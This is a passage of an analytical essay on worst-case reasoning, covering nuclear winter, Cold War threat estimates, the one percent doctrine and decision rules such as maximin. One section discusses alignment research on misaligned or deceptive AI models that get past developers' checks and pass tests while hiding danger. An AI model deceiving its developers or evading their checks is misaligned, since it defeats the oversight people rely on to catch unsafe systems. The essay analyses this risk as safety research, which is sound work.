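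The second premise can hold despite this objection if the catastrophe is large enough. Sagan calculated that extinction would prevent 500 trillion people from living, about a million times the number killed in a war with hundreds of millions of deaths. He assumed a constant population, an average lifespan of about 100 years, and that humanity would otherwise survive for ten million years. Readers who give no weight to people who will never be born will reject this figure, but even the deaths of everyone now alive would outweigh the cost of most precautions.

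Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking unfairly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the worst outcome is impossible. Sagan accused his opponents of the opposite mistake, requiring unambiguous proof that the worst was probable. Schneier would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo, but that rule works poorly when the status quo is itself dangerous, as Sagan thought the existing arsenals were. It is better to ask how likely the disaster has to be before the precaution is worth taking.

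### The break-even probability

Suppose that a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C*, whether or not the disaster happens, and removes a share *r* of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected total is the cost plus what remains of the loss:

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*.

The precaution pays if this total is smaller than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *prL*, so the precaution pays when

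*p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Below it, the precaution costs more than it can be expected to save.

To apply this to the revolver, there has to be some cost to refusing. Suppose that somebody offers you £1,000 to pull the trigger, and that you value your life at £10 million for the purpose of the calculation. Refusing removes the whole risk, so *r* is 1 and the break-even probability is

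£1,000 / £10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

With one cartridge in six chambers, the chance of death is more than 1,600 times the break-even probability. The expected loss is about £1.7 million, and you should refuse. With one cartridge in six million chambers, the chance of death is one six-hundredth of the break-even probability. The expected loss is only about £1.67, and by this calculation you should take the money. If you planned as if the gun would certainly fire, you would refuse any offer below £10 million in both cases.

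If nobody offers you anything, *C* is zero and you should refuse no matter how many chambers there are. Sagan's version includes no offer, which is partly why the answer seems so obvious.

The share *r* is easy to forget when the loss is enormous. Suppose that a measure costs £10 billion and the disaster would do £100 trillion of damage. If the measure prevents the disaster completely, it breaks even when the disaster's probability is 1 in 10,000, but if it removes only 1% of the loss, that probability must be 1 in 100. In the case of nuclear winter, *r* could be small even though *L* is huge. According to Scouras and colleagues, any major nuclear power might be able to cause a nuclear winter by itself, if the science is right, so a country that cut only its own arsenal would remain exposed.

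Some people will think that a catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected value gives it. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, argues for giving more weight to a policy's worse possible consequences while still giving some to the better ones. That would justify precautions at lower probabilities of catastrophe than expected value does, but the precautions' drawbacks would still count. A principle that ignores those drawbacks entirely is much harder to defend. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* uses formal proofs to show how difficult it is to reconcile such a principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

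### When nobody knows the probability

The formula also shows when ignorance matters. With the six-chamber gun, any number of cartridges from one to six gives a probability of death far above the break-even point of 1 in 10,000, so you can refuse without knowing the number. Now suppose the gun with six million chambers holds somewhere between one and 6,000 cartridges. The probability of death could then be anything from 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1,000, and the break-even point is 600 cartridges, so you would want to know more before deciding. A decision-maker therefore doesn't always need a precise probability, but does need some reason to think it is above the break-even point.

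The third premise can't provide that reason. If people knew nothing about the probability, it could as easily be below the break-even point as above it. Schneier says that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" because it turns attention from what people know to what they can imagine.

Usually, though, people do know something. Sagan himself insisted that being uncertain about nuclear winter did not mean knowing nothing. He cited a report in which the National Research Council judged that the effects were about as likely to be worse than its baseline as to be milder. This rough probability is more useful to a planner than knowing only that the worst could happen.

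Official probabilities can also be badly wrong. In a note added after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Sagan recalled that Soviet experts had put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000 a year. He asked how people who are unsure about such estimates should "skew" their decisions. The accident is a reason to use a higher figure, though it doesn't prove that the original was wrong. An official who thinks the true risk might be 1 in 100 can work out whether the precaution would be worthwhile at that level, but the accident doesn't justify assuming a risk of 100%.

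### Waiting for proof

The fourth premise is strongest when the only conclusive test is the disaster itself, because proof from such a test would come too late. As Sagan remarks, nobody could test the long-term effects of a nuclear war by experiment more than once.

Sagan also describes the eruption of Mount Pelée on the Caribbean island of Martinique. In early 1902 the volcano rumbled and dropped ash, and some scientists called for an evacuation. The authorities told people not to worry. On 8 May the volcano exploded and killed almost everyone in the port of St Pierre, about 26,000 people. Sagan is right that this is evidence that such denial can happen. But because he chose a volcano that erupted, the example can't show how often waiting is fatal. To estimate that, he would also have had to count the volcanoes that rumbled and then went quiet.

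Waiting for better evidence is different from waiting for proof. Researchers can measure soot, study building materials and test how crops respond to cold without a war. Sagan reasonably complained that the American research programme spent almost nothing on biology, on the grounds that scientists first had to be sure what the climate would be like after a war. He pointed out that biologists could instead expose plants and animals to a range of cold, dark and radioactive conditions. If researchers in each field wait for certainty from the field before it, those in the later fields may never start.

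Analysts can at least estimate the risk of delay. If the chance of a major nuclear war is 1% a year, a government that waits five years for better research accepts a nearly 5% chance that the war comes first. Whether that is too much depends on how much the research is likely to change the decision and on what the government could do in the meantime.

It also matters whether a choice can be undone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher. If people expect to learn more later and one of their options is irreversible, they should give extra value to the reversible ones. This supports acting early against permanent damage. But some precautions are hard to reverse too, so the same reasoning supports choosing precautions that a government can drop if the danger turns out to be small, such as a food reserve,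 which people can eat.

### When the precaution has its own worst case

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains a more basic objection from the philosopher Neil Manson. He considered a "catastrophe principle" under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. Its logic resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering. A familiar reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, Manson says, a precaution could always lead to a catastrophe itself.

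Rendall (2017) gives Manson's example in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarists to power, who could start a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, the principle forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them. Schneier makes a similar point about nuclear power. A new plant could melt down, but without it a country could run short of electricity and collapse into anarchy.

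Rendall replies that this objection defeats the argument only if the losses are infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, so every option looks equally bad. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities can still distinguish the options. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, whereas emissions cuts would lead to nuclear war only through a series of unlikely events. This is a good defence of cutting emissions, but because it depends on comparing probabilities, it is incompatible with the idea that the size of the worst outcome is enough to settle the matter.

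Another answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Daniel Steel, is that a precautionary principle should never recommend a measure that it would also forbid. If the principle forbids everything because it demands very little evidence, its users should demand more, but only enough to make it consistent. They should then choose the cheapest measure that meets this condition. Turner and Hartzell warn that raising the standard of evidence may stop the principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

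In nuclear strategy, the rival catastrophes are much less far-fetched than Manson's. Sagan considered replacing large warheads with small, accurate ones that burrow into the ground before exploding. They would start fewer fires and might not cause a nuclear winter even if thousands exploded. But he thought they would be the perfect weapon for a surprise attack, so deploying them could make a war more likely. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a billion people, and the new warheads would halve the deaths. Expected deaths would fall from 10 million a year to 5 million. But if the warheads also raised the chance of war above 2%, expected deaths would exceed the original 10 million a year.

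Fear of nuclear winter might weaken deterrence. Scouras and colleagues argue that if only one side takes the danger seriously, the other may doubt that it would retaliate and be more willing to attack. They still conclude that the United States should reconsider its strategy, because deterrence might fail anyway. They don't estimate either risk, so they establish that there is a trade-off but not which risk is larger.

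Counting future generations doesn't avoid the problem, because a larger possible loss gives more weight both to the small risks a precaution removes and to the small risks it adds. With 500 trillion lives at stake, a precaution as harmful as a million deaths would be worthwhile if it removed an extinction risk of more than 1 in 500 million. But if the precaution also added a new extinction risk of that size, the expected harm from the new risk would equal another million deaths.

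### Preparing without believing

People routinely prepare for things that they don't expect. Rendall observes that nobody believes her house will burn down next year, yet most people consider fire insurance sensible. In his example, insurance costs $200 a year and would provide $500,000 after a fire, so it breaks even at 1 in 2,500. One adviser puts the annual chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think there's a 60% chance that the first is right. The combined probability is

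0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046,

or about 1 in 2,200, and the insurance is just worth buying. You buy it even though you think that the adviser who considers it a waste of money is probably right. If you trusted that adviser 70%, the chance would fall to about 1 in 2,700 and you should keep your money.

Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* applies similar reasoning to models that predict global catastrophe, and argues that people can have prudent reasons for precaution without being convinced by the models. This also removes the apparent contradiction in Sagan, who could demand strong evidence for believing a prediction of doom and much weaker evidence for insuring against it. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people should give "greater heed" to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. Turner and Hartzell quote him and complain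 that he never says how much greater. The break-even formula gives a rough answer, which differs from one precaution to another.

The four premises therefore support taking a precaution when the disaster is plausibly likely enough to justify the precaution's drawbacks, including any new dangers it creates. This is a weaker conclusion than that we should plan as if the worst will happen. Treating the worst as certain sets *p* to 1, which would justify any precaution whose drawbacks are smaller than the loss it prevents. The "one percent doctrine" in American security policy similarly treats a one percent chance of a threat as a certainty.

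Planning only for the worst can leave people less prepared. A government convinced that nuclear war would kill everyone has no reason to store food, although stored food would save many lives if the war caused a smaller famine. Scouras and colleagues mention possible precautions, including food stocks, crops that tolerate cold and dim light, and avoiding cities as targets. They expect even limited measures to help most after wars of moderate severity, since such measures might be unnecessary after the smallest wars and could be inadequate after the largest.

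## Worst cases chosen by an opponent and worst cases left to chance

When Sagan complained about military planners' worst-case assumptions, he overlooked one good reason for them. Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for weak points. The rarity of a weakness matters less when someone is searching for it. How much less depends on what the opponent knows, what they can do and whether they want to do it. During the Cold War, American analysts often assumed the worst about their opponent's means and motives as well.

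### One bad key in a million

Suppose a faulty lock opens with its own key and with one in a million other keys. If a thousand absent-minded neighbours each try a random key, the chance that any gets in is about 1 in 1,000, but a thief who knows which key to use gets in every time.

Most thieves know less than that. A thief who can try a new key every ten seconds gets through 2,880 keys in an eight-hour night, which gives him a 0.3% chance of opening the lock. He would need almost a year of nights to try every possible key. If a careless locksmith tells him that the key is one of 500, he needs less than an hour and a half. But the risk also depends on whether anyone wants to break in. If the chance that a thief with the locksmith's tip turns up is 1 in 50 a year, the annual risk from this fault is about 2%, far more than one in a million but far less than certainty.

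An opponent also changes the value of a partial repair. Suppose the lock had ten bad keys and the locksmith eliminates nine of them.

| Who tries the lock | Chance of entry with ten bad keys | Chance of entry with one bad key |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour with one random key | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A thief who can try 2,880 keys | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| A thief who can find any bad key | 100% | 100% |

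The repair removes about nine-tenths of the risk from the neighbour and the limited thief, but none of the risk from the thief who can find any bad key.

### Why cryptographers assume an eavesdropper

Cryptographers design codes assuming that somebody is reading every message. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines a critic who finds this unrealistically pessimistic. The cryptographer can agree that usually nobody is reading the messages and still find the assumption useful, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. If no method works, the cryptographer learns that people must find another way to keep eavesdroppers away from the messages.

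Even here, cryptographers plan for the worst credible opponent rather than the worst conceivable one. They normally assume that an eavesdropper knows how the code works but doesn't have the secret key. For public-key systems, which let strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret, they also have to assume that the eavesdropper has limited computing power, because unlimited power would be enough to break any such system.

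Judging a design by its worst outcome, as maximin does, works well in cryptography. Encrypting a message takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if an eavesdropper is unlikely, and it gives the eavesdropper no reason to become more dangerous. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were expensive and gave an opponent reason to become more dangerous.

### The missile gap

Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reviews how American intelligence agencies judged the Soviet threat. Garthoff, who had worked on some of the estimates, writes that analysts who were unsure tended towards the most plausible worst case. They considered this prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Robert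 McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, defended the cautious approach in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case".

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American estimates of the future Soviet missile force rose sharply, and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". Garthoff's figures show how inaccurate these and other estimates were.

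| What the analysts estimated | Estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, estimated in 1955–57 | 700–800 | At most 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, estimated in December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1965, estimated by the US Air Force in June 1961 | Up to 1,150 | 209 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970, estimated in October 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

An enemy's search for weak points doesn't justify the high estimates of how many missiles it has. An enemy planning an attack will choose the weakest target it knows about, so it makes sense to assume its missiles would be well aimed. But the number it can fire is limited by the number it has built, which depends on factories, money and test results. The Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile.

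The Soviets hardly tested any ICBMs for a long period in 1958–59. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. Air Force analysts thought the tests had stopped because the problems had been solved and the Soviets were already deploying it. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961.

Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that part of the confusion came from comparing the number of missiles the agencies projected the Soviets *could* deploy with the number the United States *planned* to deploy. This treated a conditional estimate, of what the Soviets would deploy if they built all they could, as a forecast. The defense secretary, Thomas Gates, did not announce an estimate of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960.

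An opponent can also exploit the habit of assuming the worst. A weak government, for example, may gain a lot by seeming strong. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he said this, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

American politicians and officials had their own reasons to accept high figures. Thielmann notes that the Air Force stood to gain from them and that the Democrats won votes with them, but he doesn't claim to know either group's motives. McNamara later said in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misinterpreted the data without meaning to mislead anyone.

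The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs even though the missile gap had turned out to be imaginary. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011), said that McNamara picked a number Congress would find "acceptably large", not one he could show was strategically necessary. The scare over the gap may have affected what Congress found acceptable, but Bundy's account doesn't establish that.

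The last row of the table shows that assuming a modest opponent was no more reliable than assuming a ruthless one. From 1963 to 1968, analysts assumed that the Soviets would build only enough missiles to deter an attack, so they repeatedly predicted too few. Even the Air Force's 1964 estimate of 600 to 900 missiles for 1970 was too low.

### Team B

Critics had a legitimate complaint about the low estimates. In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed to let outside experts examine the agencies' secret data and write competing assessments. Two panels covered technical questions and a third covered Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. According to its own report, which the CIA has since released, its members were chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

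Team B concluded that the Soviets might expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly. It thought they were preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable. According to Garthoff, almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. It expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It saw no sign that economic problems were holding back the Soviet build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Ten years after Team B's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

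One of Team B's arguments shows how worst-case reasoning can become impossible to refute. American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B regarded this lack of evidence as ominous. A capable opponent does hide things, so finding nothing is weaker evidence of absence than it would be in a search for a mineral. But if finding a weapon and failing to find it both count as signs of danger, no search could reduce the estimate of the threat.

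Team B is easier to defend as an exercise than as a set of predictions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) approved of outside reviews in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*. It found the technical panels constructive but thought that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on objectives. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He argued that the official estimates had been too low for years, so it was reasonable to pick people who doubted them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the missile gap. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, said that Team B made analysts face the possibility that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war differently from Americans.

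Moynihan's argument is a good reason to hire an advocate for the pessimistic view, but not to adopt the advocate's conclusion as the official estimate. Senator Gary Hart made roughly this point in the same report, writing that worst-case analysis is valuable but that the head of the CIA also owes the president a judgement of what is likely to happen.

The official estimates soon became too high again. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that each projected Soviet weapons programme looked reasonable by itself, but that all of them together would have required a huge and very unlikely increase in spending. This was compounding conservatism, made worse by ignoring the limits of the Soviet budget. By 1986 the analysts had worked out a correction using thousands of simulations, but their proposal to explain the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate was rejected.

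Analysts who assume an opponent also tend to assume a single mind with a plan. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied Soviet documents. He concludes that the Soviet build-up resulted mainly from the inertia of the arms industry and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it, though he doesn't think the programmes were benign. If he is right, part of what looked like a strategy was closer to a process that nobody had properly directed.

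Garthoff's most important criticism is that the analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed. They rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to American weapons, or that a high American estimate could lead to a build-up that increased the threat. Soviet analysts made the same mistake, always assuming that the other side would start the war. In 1981 their intelligence services began an unusual alert for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO, and the alert peaked in late 1983. Garthoff doesn't measure how much each side's fears increased the other's forces. But unless the effect was small, overestimating the threat led to excess spending on defence and also made the disaster it was meant to guard against more likely.

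### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about two Pakistani nuclear scientists. They had met Osama bin Laden three weeks before the September 11 attacks, according to the South China Morning Post's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a review of the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book of the same name. In PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind reads out Cheney's reply that even if the chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear bomb was only 1%, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". The wording comes from Suskind's account of a private meeting.

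Cheney wanted to act as if the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, without claiming that they were. Someone buying fire insurance also acts without believing that a fire will happen, but Cheney left the probability out of the decision.

The fact that al-Qaeda was a determined enemy doesn't repair the argument. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping, a 10% chance that their help would produce a working weapon, and a 50% chance that al-Qaeda would then manage to use it. The probability of an attack by this route is

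0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. If al-Qaeda was so determined and skilful that it would certainly succeed in using the weapon, the probability doubles to 1 in 1,000. Its determination doesn't turn the first 1% into 100%, because that figure should already reflect how hard it was looking for help.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion in a city is an excellent reason to question two scientists but a much weaker reason to start a war. Someone who treats the danger as certain can't make that distinction or decide which lead to follow. An agency with 100 independent leads, each with a 1% chance of being real, can't respond to all of them as if they were certain. On average, one of the leads will be real, and there is a 37% chance that none are.

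Another problem with preparing for one imagined attack is that an opponent who can choose will choose a different one. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, reports Schneier's complaint that many security measures seem designed to stop particular "movie plots" rather than terrorism in general. The opponent's ability to choose is therefore a reason to spend on things that help against many attacks, such as investigation and emergency services.

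Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006). The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that a 1% estimate was wrong, since a 1% danger usually turns out not to be real. But Cheney told the public in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had such weapons. Whether or not officials were certain themselves, they presented the danger as a fact rather than arguing for precaution.

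### Dangerous AI models and how common they are

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote his essay after noticing that he had confused an opponent with a chance process in his own work. Researchers worry that training could produce a misaligned AI model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If capable, such a model might look for ways to get past its developers' checks. Shlegeris argues that it would be like the thief who can find any bad key, so blocking most of its strategies would achieve little.

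The training process differs from the thief in that it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so developers learn very little from the mere existence of dangerous models among its possible results. The risk depends on how common those models are. Shlegeris says that if half of the models that training might find are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. "Common" here has to mean how likely training is to arrive at such models, since dangerous models that training would never reach add nothing to the risk, however many there are.

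The risk may still be large even if no opponent is choosing the worst case. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued that training has more paths to deceptive models than to reliably safe ones. A deceptive model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. Shlegeris points out that this argument is about how common the bad results are. A critic therefore has to dispute the proportions, and can't just say that nobody is trying to build a deceptive model.

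Developers could also introduce a search by accident. Suppose that out of 1,000 training runs, 90 produce safe models that pass every test, 10 produce dangerous models that hide the danger and also pass, and 900 produce models that fail. Only 1% of the runs produce a dangerous model that passes. But if the developers keep training until a model passes and then release it, the chance that it is dangerous is 10 in 100, or 10%. The tests may still be worth having, because many of the 900 rejected models could have been dangerous too.

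AI developers also estimate the most harm that a determined person could do by misusing a model. A low figure is reassuring if the estimate is sound, because less capable people should do less harm. A high figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many people would try, whether they would have the skill and resources the estimate assumes, or how much of the harm they could have done without the model. The estimate is an upper bound only if the people making it searched for harmful uses at least as well as a real misuser would.

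## Decision rules that give priority to the worst outcome

Planners have reason to assume the worst case when guarding against a thief, because thieves search for weak points. They need another reason to judge storms and epidemics that way, and the usual one is that nobody knows the probabilities. Around 1950, Abraham Wald, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Savage worked out rules for choosing without probabilities, but these rules can give different answers even for a simple choice.

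### One barrier and four rules

Suppose the town's council can build a flood barrier for £100 million. The barrier would keep out a large flood, but the great flood would pour over it and still do £350 million of damage. The table shows the total loss, in millions of pounds, for each possible worst flood of the next fifty years.

| | No serious flood | Large flood | Great flood |
|---|---|---|---|
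| Build the barrier | 100 | 100 | 450 |
| Don't build it | 0 | 180 | 500 |

To use expected value, the council needs probabilities. Suppose they are 75%, 20% and 5%. The expected loss with the barrier is

0.75 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.05 × 450 = 117.5,

and without it the expected loss is 61, so the council shouldn't build.

Maximin compares only the worst entry in each row. Since 450 is less bad than 500, the council should build, no matter how unlikely the great flood is.

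Minimax regret compares each entry with the best entry in the same column, and the difference is the regret. If the council builds and no serious flood comes, its regret is 100. If it doesn't build, its regret is 80 in a large flood and 50 in a great one. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it favours not building over building.

The Hurwicz rule gives a weight α to the worst entry in a row and the remaining weight to the best. Building scores 450α + 100(1 − α) and not building scores 500α. The two are equal when α is 2/3, so a council that uses a larger α should build. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. The Hurwicz rule ignores the middle column, the large flood, where the barrier saves the most money.

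### The worst forecast and the worst outcome

Planners often know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. Suppose three hydrologists give the council different estimates.

| Chances of no serious flood, a large one and a great one | Expected loss with barrier | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 12%, 3% | 110.5 | 36.6 |
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 117.5 | 61 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 135 | 104 |

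In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for such cases called maxmin expected utility. It judges each option by its expected value under whichever set of probabilities is worst for that option. Here the council would compare 135 with 104 and decide not to build.

Under maxmin expected utility, the council assumes that its most pessimistic hydrologist is right and gives the great flood only a 10% chance, whereas maximin in effect gives it 100%. The two rules coincide only if the council takes seriously every possible set of probabilities, including one in which the great flood is certain. In the case of Cheney's Pakistani scientists, maxmin expected utility would have used the highest credible estimate of the danger, perhaps 3% instead of 1%, but would not have treated the danger as certain.

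*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes an experiment with two urns which shows that people often give priority to the worst outcome. One urn is half red balls and half blue, and the other holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the second urn's share of red explains this, because anyone who thinks fewer than half its balls are red should prefer to bet on blue from it. Giving priority to the worst case does explain it, because if the share of red could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the lowest chance of winning with the second urn is 30% for either colour, against 50% with the first.

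Theorists disagree about whether aversion to ambiguity is rational. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that existing theories don't show it to be rational, and proposes that people aim for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity. Farber thinks the aversion makes more sense outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, perhaps neither describes it, as if the urn also contained green balls.

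Someone can also favour worst cases without doubting the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates these two reasons, and Buchak has developed the second into a formal theory. A cautious person in her theory starts from the worst outcome and gives each possible improvement less weight than its probability, for example the square of the probability. With the middle hydrologist's figures, the loss from not building becomes

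500 − 0.95² × 320 − 0.75² × 180 ≈ 110,

and the loss from building becomes about 134. The council still shouldn't build, but the gap has narrowed from 56 to 24. If the council used cubes instead of squares, both losses would be about 150 and the choice would hardly matter.

According to Buchak, differences in attitude toward risk matter most in a single choice with very unequal outcomes, because luck tends to even out over many small gambles. She also argues that officials who don't know how cautious people are should assume people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. That assumption supports expensive climate policies.

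### A job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in a review of John Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He answered that they would use maximin, and so judge a society by how well its worst-off members do.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, which is worse than being stuck with the New York job. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could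 never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

His underlying objection is that under maximin the probability of the crash makes no difference, however small it is. He grants Rawls that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but says this happens only when expected utility would lead to much the same ones. If so, the rule is unnecessary in those cases and wrong in the rest.

This is a decisive objection to using maximin for every choice, but a weaker one to using it when nobody knows the probabilities, because airlines' crash rates are well known. Harsanyi would have people who don't know their place in society assume an equal chance of every position. That may be fair between people, but it works badly for floods. If the council gives each of its three columns a one-third chance, the expected loss is 217 with the barrier and 227 without, so it should build. Splitting the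 first column into "no flood" and "wet fields", with the same losses in both, changes nothing about the river. But with four equal chances, the expected loss becomes 187.5 with the barrier and 170 without, so the council shouldn't build.

### Four conditions for using maximin

Rawls didn't recommend maximin for every choice either. Gardiner (2004) argues that a core version of the precautionary principle applies where Rawls's conditions for maximin hold. With an addition from Gardiner's 2006 article, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions:

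1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The council's barrier does not meet the intent of the third condition, because the great flood is a disaster for the town with or without the barrier. Gardiner thinks there is a reasonable case that climate change meets the conditions.

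Climate change only partly meets the condition about probabilities, which fits melting ice better than it fits rising temperatures. Gardiner acknowledged that the IPCC had assigned probabilities to its main predictions in 2001, and his claim that probabilities are unknown rested chiefly on abrupt changes. Scientists now publish ranges of warming for each emissions scenario, although each range assumes that its scenario happens. Farber reports that the IPCC still uses the term "deep uncertainty" for the collapse of West Antarctic ice sheets if warming exceeds 3°C.

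On gains, Gardiner cites estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that Americans' income would then double by 2062 instead of 2060. This is persuasive for rich countries, but people without electricity may care a lot about what they would give up. Gardiner also says that we care little about the gains "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs". That condition is easier to meet, since even a large gain can be small compared with a catastrophe. Expected-value calculations also involve this kind of comparison. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more strictly, as requiring some outcomes to be so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

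The condition about unacceptable outcomes helps only if some other option avoids them. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) points out that no policy rules out the worst possible pandemic, so maximin provides no basis for choosing between policies. The same problem arises in climate policy, since even the lowest new scenario in Hausfather's runs has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2.5°C in 2100. Cutting emissions makes severe warming less likely, but this doesn't count as a benefit under a rule that ignores likelihood. Officials could relax the rule to consider that cuts lower the chance, even if they don't know by how much.

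Phillips-Robins also objects that testing whether a threat is realistic brings probabilities back into the decision. He suggests that a 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. If officials need such numbers to set the threshold, he says, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from David Resnik, who judges a threat's plausibility by scientific arguments such as precedent and analogy. This method can separate a collapsing ice sheet from a black hole that swallows the planet without numerical probabilities, but it can't determine which of two plausible threats deserves more money.

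The four conditions will seldom all hold at once. The cases most likely to meet them are cheap precautions against serious, poorly understood dangers, such as keeping food in reserve against sudden global cooling. Even a food reserve, though, reduces deaths without guaranteeing an acceptable outcome. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, but insurers use probabilities to set premiums, so the first condition holds only for a customer who doesn't know those probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture it better.

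### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, but he makes an exception for catastrophes. Farber describes several versions of this exception. The mildest only requires regulators to consider very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger one has them buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, with the size of the margin depending on its cost. The strictest has them identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

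In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough that cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating it anyway, so maximin adds nothing. The other two are heavy tails and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein sees a problem with maximin if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice large gains. Sunstein (2024) still treats the question as open, and a note to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

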